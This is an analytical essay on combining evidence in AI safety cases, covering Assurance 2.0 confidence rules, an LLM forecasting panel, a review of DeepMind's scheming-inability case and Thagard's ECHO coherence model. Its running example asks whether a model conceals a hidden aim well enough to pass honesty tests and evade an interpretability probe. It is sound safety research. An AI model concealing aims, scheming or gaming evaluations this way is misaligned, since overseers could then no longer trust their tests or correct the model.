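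Partitioned subclaims each cover a separate part of the problem, such as one hazard. Suppose 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else, and confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%. The combined confidence is the weighted average, 90.5%. Contained subclaims cover only what another subclaim already covers, so they add nothing and the assessor uses the largest confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments except as a worst case for supposedly diverse evidence. Cumulative subclaims build on one another, so the assessor multiplies together the confidence in each, given that the earlier ones are true.

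Applying all of these rules to the same three illustrative figures, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, shows how much depends on the choice:

| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All required, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | 0.75 |
| Cumulative, with each figure conditional on the earlier subclaims | Multiply the confidences | 0.77 |
| Partitioned, with equal weights | Average the confidences | 0.92 |
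| Contained | Take the largest | 0.95 |
| Diverse and independent | Multiply the doubts | 0.9995 |

The remaining doubt is 500 times larger in the top row than in the bottom row. An assessor who avoids a probability table this way must instead judge how the subclaims are related, and that judgement can matter more than any of the three numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying several rules when the relation is unclear. For two diverse subclaims at 49% each, multiplying doubts gives 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

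The side-claim is meant to account for this uncertainty, but it does so crudely. In the example of the unreachable code, the team is only 90% confident that the two methods are adequately diverse and independent, so the calculation multiplies 99.5% by 0.9 to get about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% justified by testing alone. The multiplication gives the claim no credit if the side-claim is false, even though the test results would still support the claim if the methods were not independent.

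Applying the diversity rule directly to E1, E2 and E3 also counts the prior three times. Bloomfield and Rushby take confidence in an evidential claim to be its posterior probability, which already includes the prior. From a prior of 0.8, the honesty tests alone would bring H to 0.864, the probe alone to 0.878 and the training review alone to 0.889. If the reviewer treats these as three diverse lines of support and multiplies the doubts, she gets a confidence of 0.998, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.958 for the same three independent items. Under the diversity rule, even three worthless items, each leaving H at 0.8, would give 0.992. The earlier weighing of evidence should exclude worthless items, but it does not correct the overcounting of weak ones. A reviewer who has a likelihood ratio for each item would do better to add the logarithms of those ratios.

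### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference also requires fewer numbers, because the assessor specifies only the part of the prior she can defend, such as a 95% probability that a system has no critical faults. The calculation then fills in the rest in the way least favourable to the system.

Suppose the system runs for n hours without a critical failure, and the question is whether it will run for another 10n. Let x be the probability that a faulty version would have survived the first n hours. If its failure rate is constant, it would survive all 11n hours with probability x¹¹, so:

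P(no failure in the next 10n hours) = (0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x)

If x is near 0, testing would have exposed the fault, and if x is near 1, the fault is too rare to cause a failure in either period. In the worst case, where x is about 0.78, the system still has a 96.4% chance of running for another 10n hours without failure. An assessor who instead began by treating all failure rates as equally credible would put that chance at only about 9%.

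Bloomfield and Rushby use this reasoning to explain how regulators can justify certifying aircraft. Showing by testing alone that critical failures occur less than once in 10⁹ hours would take about 115,000 years. With strong prior confidence in the software, perhaps 10,000 hours would be enough to justify the first few months of service with a few aircraft. Each period without failure then helps justify a longer period of service.

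The method suits a claim about visible failures better than it suits H. A model that behaves well until its circumstances change does not have a constant failure rate. It could pass every test and then fail, in which case testing would add nothing to the assessor's initial 95% confidence. Taking the worst case is still useful for single items of evidence. Given the earlier range of 0.58 to 0.96 for H, a conservative assessor would report 0.58.

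### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability does not show how much evidence lies behind it. Subjective logic, developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. To turn an opinion into a probability, the assessor assigns part of the uncertainty to belief according to a base rate, the probability she would give the claim without any evidence:

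probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

Suppose researchers try the probe on eight model organisms and it reads seven correctly. The standard conversion divides the counts of successes and failures each by the number of trials plus 2, and treats the remainder as uncertainty. Belief that the probe will read such a model correctly is then 0.7, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.2. With a base rate of 0.5, the probability is 0.8. If the researchers tried 80 model organisms and the probe read 70 correctly, uncertainty would fall to 0.02 and the probability would be 0.87. The two probabilities are fairly close, but the next few results could change the assessor's estimate far more after the smaller trial.

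The training review has no counts to convert, so the reviewer has to choose the split herself. She might put belief in its conclusion at 0.5, disbelief at 0.1 and uncertainty at 0.4. The resulting probability is 0.7 with a base rate of 0.5 and 0.82 with a base rate of 0.8. She has stated her ignorance more openly, but she has supplied three independent numbers instead of one, and the base rate acts as a prior.

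Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such methods are plausible for judging evidence, and note that other researchers have used Jøsang's scheme for single items and for whole safety arguments. They consider it a poor fit for Assurance 2.0, where assessors deal with disbelief by resolving defeaters, so a finished case contains only positive claims and the numbers measure its strength. They think subjective logic, like the related Dempster–Shafer theory, is an attempt to judge an argument's logic, objections and strength all at once. This is a good objection if the defeaters have been resolved. Defeaters about hidden aims may not be, and a scheme like Jøsang's can then record the remaining disbelief and ignorance, which Assurance 2.0 would require assessors to resolve first.

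### A cyber-misuse case and a panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues tried the 2024 version of Assurance 2.0 on a published template for a safety case about cyberattacks. The template is an "inability" argument, which holds that a model cannot cause the harm. One part deals with novel attacks, which nobody can test for in advance. The claim is that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. To do this, the developer must detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five, and take the model offline within one more.

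To show how the arithmetic works, they assumed probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three subclaims given their evidence, and further values for the side-claims. The product method gave the seven-day claim a confidence of 0.2. The sum of doubts gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. They calculated that 95% confidence in the claim would require about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. They doubted that anyone could be that confident in a claim about the future, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. The seven-day claim is only a small part of the safety case.

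The newer rules would not bring the developer in the example any closer to releasing the model. When Bloomfield and Rushby returned to the example, they classed the subclaims as cumulative, because the developer can't revise the safety case in response to an attack that it has not detected. Confidence is therefore still calculated as a product, 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or 0.22. They now consider this calculation exact, whereas they had previously regarded it as an approximation.

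Barrett and colleagues also looked for a more repeatable way to obtain the input probabilities. They adapted the Delphi method, a standard forecasting technique in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. They used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, in place of the experts and assigned them 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The rounds stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave most weight to the instances whose answers varied least between rounds.

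They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were posted after the model's training data ended and have since resolved. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the site's forecasters and, on this set, was better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. They then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was to prove correct. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the suggestions that serious attacks may stay undisclosed (69%) and that developers have reasons not to shut a model down (67%). It gave 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme and so get round the fine-tuning used to bring out their abilities. Over ten runs, the standard deviations were between 4 and 7 percentage points.

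The small spread shows that the procedure is repeatable, which was one of its purposes, but not that 19% is a good estimate. Fifty instances of one model share its training data and blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people who had studied the question separately. Weighting by steadiness also gives high weight to an instance that is consistently wrong. The Metaculus questions had known answers, but nobody has a list of models correctly labelled as schemers to check the panel against. Barrett and colleagues call the approach experimental and suggest adding human experts. They also propose using the probabilities to decide which defeaters to investigate first, and rough figures may be good enough for that.

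### An external review without numbers

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) applies Assurance 2.0 to a real developer's argument, Google DeepMind's published case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The team also included the cyber study's lead author. DeepMind's claim is about ability, so it differs from H, but much of the evidence is similar. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

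DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most capable humans, and basic awareness of its own situation. It then cited behavioural tests on which the model had done poorly. The reviewers looked for defeaters of the premise about stealth and found some in ordinary accidents. In 2012, a faulty software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes, without anyone having to hide anything. The example weakens DeepMind's supporting claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, although an accident is not a case of scheming.

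The reviewers weighed the test results using the comparison behind Good's measure but declined to give point estimates, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the items of evidence overlapped. More precise arithmetic also would not have settled the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right ability and whether the results would carry over to real use.

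They graded the evidence in words instead: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. They assessed six claims and rated the evidence "moderate" for three and "weak" for three. The evidence moderately supported narrow claims about how the model had performed on the tests. The safety case depends on broader claims that the model lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment, and the evidence supported those only weakly.

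The reviewers found that the grading forced them to examine the evidence from several angles, but judged the outputs "not directly useful". They recommended the exercise to others if time permits. They did not assess overall confidence in the case because it still had logical gaps and unresolved defeaters, which under Assurance 2.0 must be dealt with before confidence is quantified.

The grades would have been hard to combine in any case, because "weak" might mean a likelihood ratio of 1.2 or of 2. Three independent items with a ratio of 1.2 would raise a prior of 0.8 to 0.87. With a ratio of 2, they would raise it to 0.97, which leaves about a quarter as much doubt.

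## The case for explanatory coherence

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had grades such as "weak" and "moderate" but no rule for combining them. Explanatory coherence has a rule for combining a different kind of judgement, about which claims explain which facts. The philosopher Paul Thagard proposed the theory in *Explanatory coherence* (1989), along with ECHO, a program that computes it. The idea that we should accept a claim mainly because of what it explains is old. Aristotle discussed inferring that the planets are near from the fact that they do not twinkle, which their nearness would explain.

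### Seven principles

Two propositions "cohere" if they hold together and "incohere" if they resist holding together. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, lists seven principles:

1. Symmetry: if one proposition coheres with another, the other coheres with it. The same goes for incoherence.
2. Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and hypotheses that explain something together cohere with each other. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these ties are.
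3. Analogy: if two similar hypotheses explain two similar facts, the hypotheses cohere with each other, and so do the facts.
4. Data priority: a report of an observation has some acceptability of its own.
5. Contradiction: propositions that contradict each other incohere.
6. Competition: two hypotheses that explain the same fact incohere, unless one helps to explain the other or the two jointly explain something.
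7. Acceptability: how acceptable a proposition is depends on its coherence with the rest of the system. A hypothesis loses some acceptability if it explains only a little of the relevant evidence and nothing else explains the rest.

Most of the ties come from the second principle. Thagard uses "explain" more narrowly than "logically imply". General relativity and today's baseball scores together imply everything that relativity implies alone, but a scientist "would be laughed off the podium" for claiming that the two jointly explain the motion of the planets.

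Under the competition principle, hypotheses can compete even if both could be true. A meteorite and a fall in sea level might each have helped to kill off the dinosaurs, but scientists treat them as alternatives, so the theory does too. Data priority gives observations some initial acceptability, but a report that fits badly with accepted hypotheses can still be rejected. The last clause of the seventh principle deals with theories that are the best available but still poor. An economic theory that explained the crashes of 1929 and 1987 but no other downturn would deserve little acceptance, even if it had no competitor.

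### How ECHO computes a score

ECHO represents each proposition by a unit with an activation, a number from −1 (rejected) to 1 (accepted). The final activation is the proposition's acceptability. The user specifies what explains what, what contradicts what, and which propositions are data. The program then creates an excitatory link, with a positive weight, between each pair of propositions that cohere, and an inhibitory link, with a negative weight, between each pair that incohere. It also links each piece of data to a special evidence unit, whose activation is always 1.

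All the other units start at 0. In each cycle, the program works out a unit's net input by multiplying the activation of every linked unit by the weight of the link and adding up the results. It then updates the unit's activation, a:

new a = a × (1 − decay) + net × (1 − a), if net is positive

new a = a × (1 − decay) + net × (a + 1), otherwise

Activation spreads from the evidence unit to the data, from the data to the hypotheses that explain them, and from there to any higher-level hypotheses. Decay moves every unit's activation towards 0, and the factors (1 − a) and (a + 1) keep activations between −1 and 1. The cycles continue until the activations stop changing.

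The default parameters are 0.04 for excitation, −0.06 for inhibition and 0.05 for decay. If an explanation uses two hypotheses, the program halves the excitatory weights to 0.02. Thagard chose the defaults after running most of his major examples 1,000 times, varying each parameter between 0.01 and 0.1. The program worked well as long as excitation was low relative to inhibition.

A unit stops changing when decay removes as much activation as the net input adds. For a positive net input, this means that 0.05a = net × (1 − a), so the unit settles at:

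a = net / (net + 0.05)

A net input of 0.05 therefore gives a score of 0.5, and doubling the input raises the score only to 0.67.

### The running example in ECHO

In the input for the invented model, H explains E1, E2 and E3. R explains E1 and E2, because a model that conceals its aim well would pass honesty tests and might also avoid triggering the probe, but R does not explain why the training review found nothing. H and R contradict each other, and the three items of evidence are data. The scores below assume that the links from the evidence unit also have a weight of 0.04 and that a single link with a weight of −0.06 joins H and R.

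With only E1 and E2 in the network, H and R have identical links, so they must receive identical scores. Each item of evidence scores 0.04 after one cycle, and each hypothesis scores 0.0032 after two. The scores eventually settle at 0.573 for each item of evidence and 0.338 for each hypothesis. At that point, each hypothesis receives 0.046 from the evidence and loses 0.020 to its rival, which leaves the net input of about 0.026 needed to maintain a score of 0.34.

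When the reviewer adds E3, H rises to 0.52 and R falls to 0.24. H rises because three items of evidence now support it. R still has two, and E3 doesn't count against it directly, but the stronger H inhibits it more, so its net input drops from 0.026 to 0.015. The weaker R then inhibits H less, which raises H slightly further. E1 and E2 rise slightly to 0.58 because H has gained more than R has lost. E3 is slightly lower, at 0.55, because only one hypothesis explains it.

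These scores are not probabilities, and nothing in them corresponds to the reviewer's 4:1 prior. H scores higher than R because it explains one more item. ECHO counts any proposition with a positive activation as accepted, so it has accepted both H and R even though they contradict each other.

Eliasmith and Thagard (1997), in *Waves, Particles, and Explanatory Coherence*, say that this will not happen if the inhibitory default is stronger than the excitatory one. They define coherence as a problem of sorting propositions into accepted and rejected so that the satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight. An excitatory link is satisfied if both propositions are accepted or both are rejected, and an inhibitory link if one is accepted and the other rejected. Here, however, rejecting R would satisfy the inhibitory link between the rivals, which has a weight of 0.06, but break R's links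 to E1 and E2, which have a combined weight of 0.08. The most coherent solution therefore accepts both rivals, and R's score drops below zero only if the inhibition is stronger than about −0.08.

In practice, the inhibition may well be that strong. H and R contradict each other and also compete to explain E1 and E2, and Thagard's chapter does not specify whether such a pair gets one inhibitory link or several. The table gives the scores with the inhibition doubled, and also with two changes to what explains what:

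| Change to the input | H | R | Added hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.24 | |
| Inhibition between H and R doubled | 0.71 | −0.47 | |
| "Training rewarded no hidden aim" explains H and E3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| "The review missed something" helps R to explain E3 | 0.58 | 0.27 | −0.27 |

The third row gives the scores after the network is rearranged to address a possible objection. The original input treats the absence of a hidden aim as the explanation for a clean training review, which is odd. A more natural account is that training rewarded no hidden aim, which explains both why the model has none and why the review found nothing. This change hardly affects the scores, so the reviewer doesn't need to decide which arrangement is right.

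The last row is less reassuring, because raising a doubt about the reviewers increases the activation of H. Someone who suspects R will reply that the reviewers could have missed something, and R together with this suggestion explains E3. But the explanation needs two hypotheses, so its links are weak, and the suggestion competes with H, which pushes the suggestion's activation down to −0.27. A negative activation passing through an inhibitory link supports the hypothesis at the other end, in this case H. Under Assurance 2.0, the same suggestion would be an unresolved defeater. To raise its activation in ECHO, the critic would have to add data that the suggestion explains, such as earlier reviews that had missed a reward.

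### Light waves, a burglar alarm and a murder charge

Advocates support the theory mainly by running ECHO on past disputes and comparing its scores with what people concluded. Eliasmith and Thagard ran it on the nineteenth-century debate over whether light is a wave or a stream of particles. Their input comes from a table published in 1833 by Baden Powell, a supporter of the wave theory. Powell listed many optical phenomena and marked each theory's explanation of each one as perfect, imperfect or missing.

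The resulting network has 31 propositions. Two are the wave theory's hypotheses that light is a wave and that its vibrations are transverse. Five belong to the particle theory, which needed auxiliary hypotheses such as Newton's theory of "fits", that particles alternate between being easily reflected and easily transmitted. The rest are 23 observations and one false prediction. The particle theory held that forces at the edges of a slit bend light, so the slit's mass and shape should affect the bending, but they do not.

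The wave theory explains 21 of the observations, 20 of them with the single hypothesis that light is a wave. The particle theory explains 11, and needs an auxiliary hypothesis for four of these. ECHO gave "light is a wave" a score of 0.94 and "light is a series of particles" a score of −0.85. The hypothesis of transverse vibrations scored 0.67, and the four auxiliary particle hypotheses scored between −0.57 and −0.66. The wave theory scored higher because it explained more, needed fewer assumptions and did not lead to the false prediction.

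The scores are also evidence of how strongly rivals inhibit each other. Under the update rule, a score of −0.85 requires a net input of about −0.28. A single link of −0.06 from each of the two wave hypotheses would supply only −0.10, and the links to the rejected auxiliary hypotheses cannot make up the difference, because the 11 observations that the particle theory explains push its score upwards. The program must have inhibited the particle theory more strongly than that, presumably because the rivals competed over so many observations. If the program treated H and R the same way, it would reject R.

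The case is a fairly easy test of the theory, because counting the entries in Powell's table, 21 against 11, gives the same winner as ECHO. Much of the judgement was made in compiling the table. Powell recorded that a Mr Potter and a Mr Barton disputed some of his "perfect" marks for the wave theory, and ECHO's input follows Powell. The input also treats imperfect explanations as equal to perfect ones, which sometimes helped the particle theory. Compared with a simple count, ECHO adds a consistent way of penalising auxiliary hypotheses and false predictions.

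Thagard also tested ECHO on a puzzle that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had used to illustrate Bayesian networks. Mr Holmes is at work when his neighbour Watson, a practical joker, calls to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. The radio then reports an earthquake. In Thagard's input, a burglary would explain the alarm, while an earthquake would explain both the alarm and the radio report. Watson's call could be explained by the alarm, or by a joke together with a silent alarm. The call and the report are the data. ECHO accepts the earthquake and rejects the burglary because the two hypotheses compete and the earthquake explains more. A Bayesian network reaches a similar result by explaining away, as in the earlier example of the faulty probe.

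This simple input leaves out how often burglaries and earthquakes set off alarms. If Holmes knows these rates, he can attach strengths to the explanations, such as 0.8 for the burglary and 0.1 for the earthquake. He can also enter the local burglary rate as a hypothesis that explains both the burglary and the crime statistics. A reviewer could use the same methods to record that R explains a clean probe reading less well than H does, or that hidden aims are rare. She would then be supplying numbers again, and to record that hidden aims are rare, she would need statistics on them to enter as data.

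The legal applications are harder to assess as evidence for the method. Thagard modelled, among others, the case of Claus von Bülow, whom one jury convicted of attempting to murder his wife and another acquitted. Juries can be wrong, so a program's output can match a verdict and still be false. A match with scientists' choice of theory is better evidence when later work has confirmed that choice, although the person who writes the program's input usually knows how the dispute ended.

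### Why advocates prefer explanations to probabilities

The most important argument is that people can often say what explains what when they cannot supply a probability. Eliasmith and Thagard give the example of estimating the probability that the theory of fits is correct given that thin plates show colours. That probability is less than 1, since other theories might account for the colours, but there is little else to go on. Yet anyone who understands the theory can say that it explains the colours. To model the debate about light, ECHO needed 33 statements about explanations, two contradictions and a list of the data. A Bayesian network for the same propositions would need 184 conditional probabilities, although Thagard has shown that ECHO's input can in principle be translated into such a network.

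This argument applies to evidence about hidden aims at least as well as to optics. A reviewer may not know whether a concealing model would get past the probe 30% or 80% of the time, but can still say that successful concealment would explain a clean reading. But ECHO's basic input is the same at either rate. If concealing models almost never get past the probe, E2 is strong evidence for H, yet in the network above it supports H and R equally.

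Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when they decide whether something causes a disease. Many rely on nine considerations that the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill listed in 1965, but it is unclear why these should justify a causal conclusion or how to weigh them together. In *How do medical researchers make causal inferences?*, Dammann, Poston and Thagard argue that the considerations matter because they contribute to explanatory coherence, and they use ECHO to combine them.

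Advocates also value ECHO's comparison of H with rival hypotheses. If a developer lists only the evidence that H explains, ECHO has nothing to compare H with. The rival used in the Bayesian network, "not-H", doesn't work in ECHO because it doesn't explain anything. The reviewer must describe a specific alternative and say which results it would explain, and she may then notice that the hypothesis that the model is concealing something explains the honesty test results perfectly well.

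The comparison includes only rivals that someone has thought of. The philosopher Peter Achinstein, who had given a probabilistic account of the debate about light, argued that a hypothesis needs independent support as well as the ability to explain the facts. On his account, the wave theorists first had grounds for thinking that light was either a wave or a stream of particles, and then showed that the particle theory was improbable. Eliasmith and Thagard reply that he cites no text in which the wave theorists argued for the first step. Light might in principle have been something else, "perhaps an emanation from the incorporeal minds of divine beings", but only two theories had any record of explaining things, so it was reasonable to choose between them.

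That reply is convincing when scientists can revise their choice later. It is weaker for a decision to release a model, because the developer needs H to be true, not merely better than the listed alternatives. For example, a model might have no stable aim during testing but acquire one in use. H would still score higher than R, and the score would not show that the reviewer had left out a possibility. Philosophers have also proved some discouraging results about whether coherence makes a claim likely to be true at all.

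Explanatory coherence was also attractive in the 1990s because it was quick to compute. Each unit needs only the activations of its neighbours, and Thagard's 15 applications together took less than two minutes on a workstation of the time. He found that larger networks did not take more cycles to settle, but he could not prove that this would always hold, and some networks may oscillate without ever settling. Speed matters less on modern computers, but the method also requires little input, which is still an advantage when a safety case contains dozens of claims and is revised with each new model.

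Finally, advocates say ECHO resembles human thought. *Evaluating Explanations in Law, Science, and Everyday Life*, a review of the theory, calls it a psychologically plausible account of how people judge competing explanations, and Eliasmith and Thagard cite experiments in support. If assessors think this way, an ECHO network may record their reasoning more faithfully than a probability table would, and colleagues could then criticise that reasoning. But people make mistakes when they reason, so ECHO's resemblance to human thought does not make its conclusions more reliable.

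Thagard conjectures that explanatory coherence works best for social reasoning, followed by scientific, legal and medical reasoning, and that probability is better for diagnosing faults in machines and best for games of chance. A conventional safety case belongs near the probabilistic end of this list, because engineers can count the failures of components such as relays and reactor software. Judging whether a model has a hidden aim looks more like social reasoning, in which people infer one another's motives from what they say and do. This favours coherence, provided that a model's behaviour reveals its aims in roughly the way that a person's does.

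### Coherence as a set of questions

Assessors can also use coherence without computing a score. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) proposed a way to check whether the people who decide to deploy a model understand the case for doing so. Their criteria include three kinds of coherence, which they assess with questions instead of numbers. They use "coherence" to mean consistency and mutual support among the parts of an account, which is broader than Thagard's notion because the support need not come from explanation.

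Internal coherence concerns whether the safety argument is consistent and supports its top claim with enough confidence. For most of this, Barrett and colleagues rely on Assurance 2.0, which requires that the logic be valid, that the argument survive the search for defeaters, and that assessors treat residual doubts consistently. Barrett and colleagues also ask whether, across the whole case, the written narrative agrees with the formal argument, evidence for one part weakens another, and terms keep the same meaning even where safety and security specialists use them differently.

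Asking the question about evidence could reveal a conflict that checking each item separately would miss. Suppose the developer of the invented model defends E1 by arguing that the model cannot tell when it is being tested. Elsewhere in the safety case, the developer cites the model's detailed knowledge of its own circumstances as a reason to trust it with complex work. Each statement may be well supported, but together they make the honesty tests less convincing.

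External coherence is how well the case fits with other safety cases and with what is known elsewhere. The developer should show where the case agrees with them, and identify and explain anything new or surprising. If other laboratories had found that similar probes often miss hidden aims, the developer would have to explain why finding none with this probe is stronger evidence. Barrett and colleagues also suggest asking whether the case still makes sense from the viewpoints of different roles and subsystems, and treating any conflict between them as a possible defeater.

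Coherence is pathological when an author achieves it by leaving things out. Barrett and colleagues warn that organisational myths, after-the-fact rationalisations and over-polished safety cases can all be highly coherent. They want assessors to ask whether a case's authors have excluded awkward facts, smoothed away dissenting experts' views, or seriously considered alternative explanations. They also want assessors to ask whether the case acknowledges doubts in one place but neutralises them overall, whether it is coherent only because its authors have narrowed the system boundary, and whether it absorbs anomalies too easily.

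ECHO needs this check as much as a written argument does. Suppose the model once lied about its goals outside the tests, which R explains and H does not. If the network included that observation, H and R would each explain three items and tie at 0.46. If the developer leaves it out, H leads by 0.52 to 0.24, and the scores do not show that anything is missing.

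## Whether agreement among evidence makes a claim more likely to be true

A high ECHO score means that a claim fits well with the evidence, and advocates treat this fit as a reason to believe the claim. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, start from the ordinary view that a coherent story gives us at least some reason to believe it. Coherentism develops this view into a philosophical theory, in which a belief is justified by cohering with other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two traditional objections: internal fit does not connect a set of beliefs to the world, and any coherent set may have an equally coherent rival that contradicts it. For example, a model might pass a test because it is honest or because it is concealing something, and both explanations are coherent.

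Since the 1990s, philosophers have used probability to make the dispute precise. They ask whether greater coherence makes a set of claims more likely to be true, and under what conditions.

### Two ways to measure coherence

A probabilistic coherence measure is a formula that defines, from probabilities alone, how well a set of propositions hang together. Tomoji Shogenji proposed this one in 1999:

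Shogenji's ratio = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

The ratio is 1 if A and B are independent and higher if each makes the other more probable. David Glass and Erik Olsson separately suggested a measure of overlap:

overlap = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

Overlap runs from 0, when A and B can't both be true, to 1, when they are true in exactly the same circumstances. The table shows both measures for an example from Olsson's *The Impossibility of Coherence* (2005), in which pairs of witnesses name the culprit in a crime. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, only one of whom is guilty.

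| What the two witnesses say | Probability that both are right | Overlap | Shogenji's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both: "Steve" | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Both: "Steve, Martin or David" | 0.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| One: "Steve, Martin or David"; the other: "Steve, John or James" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The probability that both witnesses are right is a poor measure of coherence, because it ranks complete agreement on Steve no higher than the partial agreement in the last row. The other two measures distinguish these cases but differ on the first two rows. Olsson suggests that overlap measures how much the witnesses agree, while Shogenji's ratio measures how striking their agreement is.

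With the illustrative figures from the Bayesian network, the probability of passing the honesty tests is 0.88, of a clean probe reading 0.82, and of both 0.744. The overlap is high, at 0.78, mainly because each result was likely anyway. Shogenji's ratio is only 1.03. Philosophers have proposed several other measures, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on which is best.

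Adding a claim can make a story more coherent but less probable. Suppose Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. The two claims fit together badly until Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin. But all three claims are less likely to be true together than the first two are. The philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield used an argument of this kind to conclude that coherence does not lead to truth. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that the comparison must include Rick's report as evidence. The probability of all three claims given three reports can exceed the probability of two claims given two reports. Similarly, adding an explanation to a safety case makes the case more likely to be true only if there is some evidence for that explanation.

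### Agreeing witnesses

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make that story nearly certain, provided each has at least a little credibility. Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism in the 1980s, thought this condition unnecessary. He argued that if the witnesses were independent, enough agreement would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if a single report provided no evidence by itself.

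Probability theory supports Lewis if each report by itself leaves the probability of the claim unchanged and the reports are conditionally independent. The first assumption means that each report is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The second means that the likelihood ratios of agreeing reports can be multiplied. The combined ratio is therefore 1 for any number of reports, and the claim is exactly as probable as before.

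Agreement makes a claim more likely only if the individual reports have some credibility, but even slight credibility is enough. If each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, the figure used earlier for the probe, one report raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.64. Two agreeing reports raise it to 0.76, because their combined ratio is 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 and 3.24 / 4.24 = 0.76. Ten raise it to 0.997.

A safety test adds no evidence if a model hiding its aims is just as likely to pass it, however many similar tests agree. Suppose a model passes each of 100 honesty tests with a probability of 0.95 whether or not it has a hidden aim. A reviewer who starts at 0.8 for H should still be at 0.8 after 100 passes. If she treats each pass as a report that H is true, the reports agree completely and have the maximum overlap of 1, because overlap depends on the content of the reports and not on whether the tests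 can detect anything.

Passing more tests can even make H less likely. With the earlier pass rates of 0.96 for a model without a hidden aim and 0.99 for one that carefully conceals such an aim, ten independent passes would lower the probability of H from 0.8 to about 0.75.

Lewis's reasoning also depends on many false stories being possible. If two liars each choose at random from a thousand stories, they will tell the same one only one time in a thousand, so their agreement would be surprising. A pass-or-fail test has only two outcomes, and a concealing model tries to pass, so repeated passes are unsurprising if R is true.

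### Why no measure tracks truth in every case

Even when reports are independent and individually credible, it does not follow that a more coherent set is more likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, show that four plausible assumptions contradict one another:

- Separability: other things being equal, the more coherent a set of reported claims is, the more confident we should be that they are all true.
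- Holism: coherence applies to sets of claims, not just to a single claim and its background.
- Ordering: of any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other, and these rankings are consistent.
- Probabilism: coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims and their combinations.

In their model, each claim has its own independent source, and all the sources are equally reliable. "Other things being equal" means that the two sets have equally reliable sources and the same prior probability that every claim is true. Let x be 1 divided by the likelihood ratio of a single report, and let aᵢ be the prior probability that exactly i claims are false. For three claims:

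P(all true, given the reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of three claims. Their measure of reliability is 1 − x, which the table converts into likelihood ratios:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that none is false (a₀) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exactly one is false (a₁) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exactly two are false (a₂) | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All three are false (a₃) | 0.55 | 0.05 |
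| Probability that all are true, likelihood ratio 10 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Probability that all are true, likelihood ratio 2 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Good sources rarely make two mistakes, so with a likelihood ratio of 10 most of the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that exactly one claim is false. Set B does better because that possibility is less likely in set B. With weaker sources, two mistakes are a serious risk, and set B does worse because its prior probability of two false claims is 0.70. According to the formula, the change happens at a likelihood ratio of 5.

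A coherence measure that depends only on the claims must rank the sets the same way on both sides of that point. It will therefore be wrong for good sources if it ranks A higher, or for weak sources if it ranks B higher. The conflict doesn't arise for sets of two claims with the same prior, so three is the smallest number of claims that produces it. Bovens and Hartmann would give up Ordering, because some pairs of sets may not be comparable.

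Olsson objects that a measure could avoid this counterexample by giving both sets the same score. His own result deals with a simpler case, in which two witnesses make the same claim. Each witness is either completely reliable or completely unreliable, and the assessor gives each a probability r of being reliable. An unreliable witness makes the claim with a probability equal to its prior, h, whether or not it is true. Given both reports, the probability of the claim is:

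(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

A specific claim is less probable at the start than a vague one, but agreement on it is better evidence that the witnesses are reliable. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the assessor trusted the witnesses to begin with. If r is 0.5, the claim has a probability of 0.93 when the witnesses name Steve (h = 0.1) and 0.89 when they say "Steve, Martin or David" (h = 0.3). If r is 0.05, the order reverses, with 0.21 for Steve alone and 0.37 for "Steve, Martin or David".

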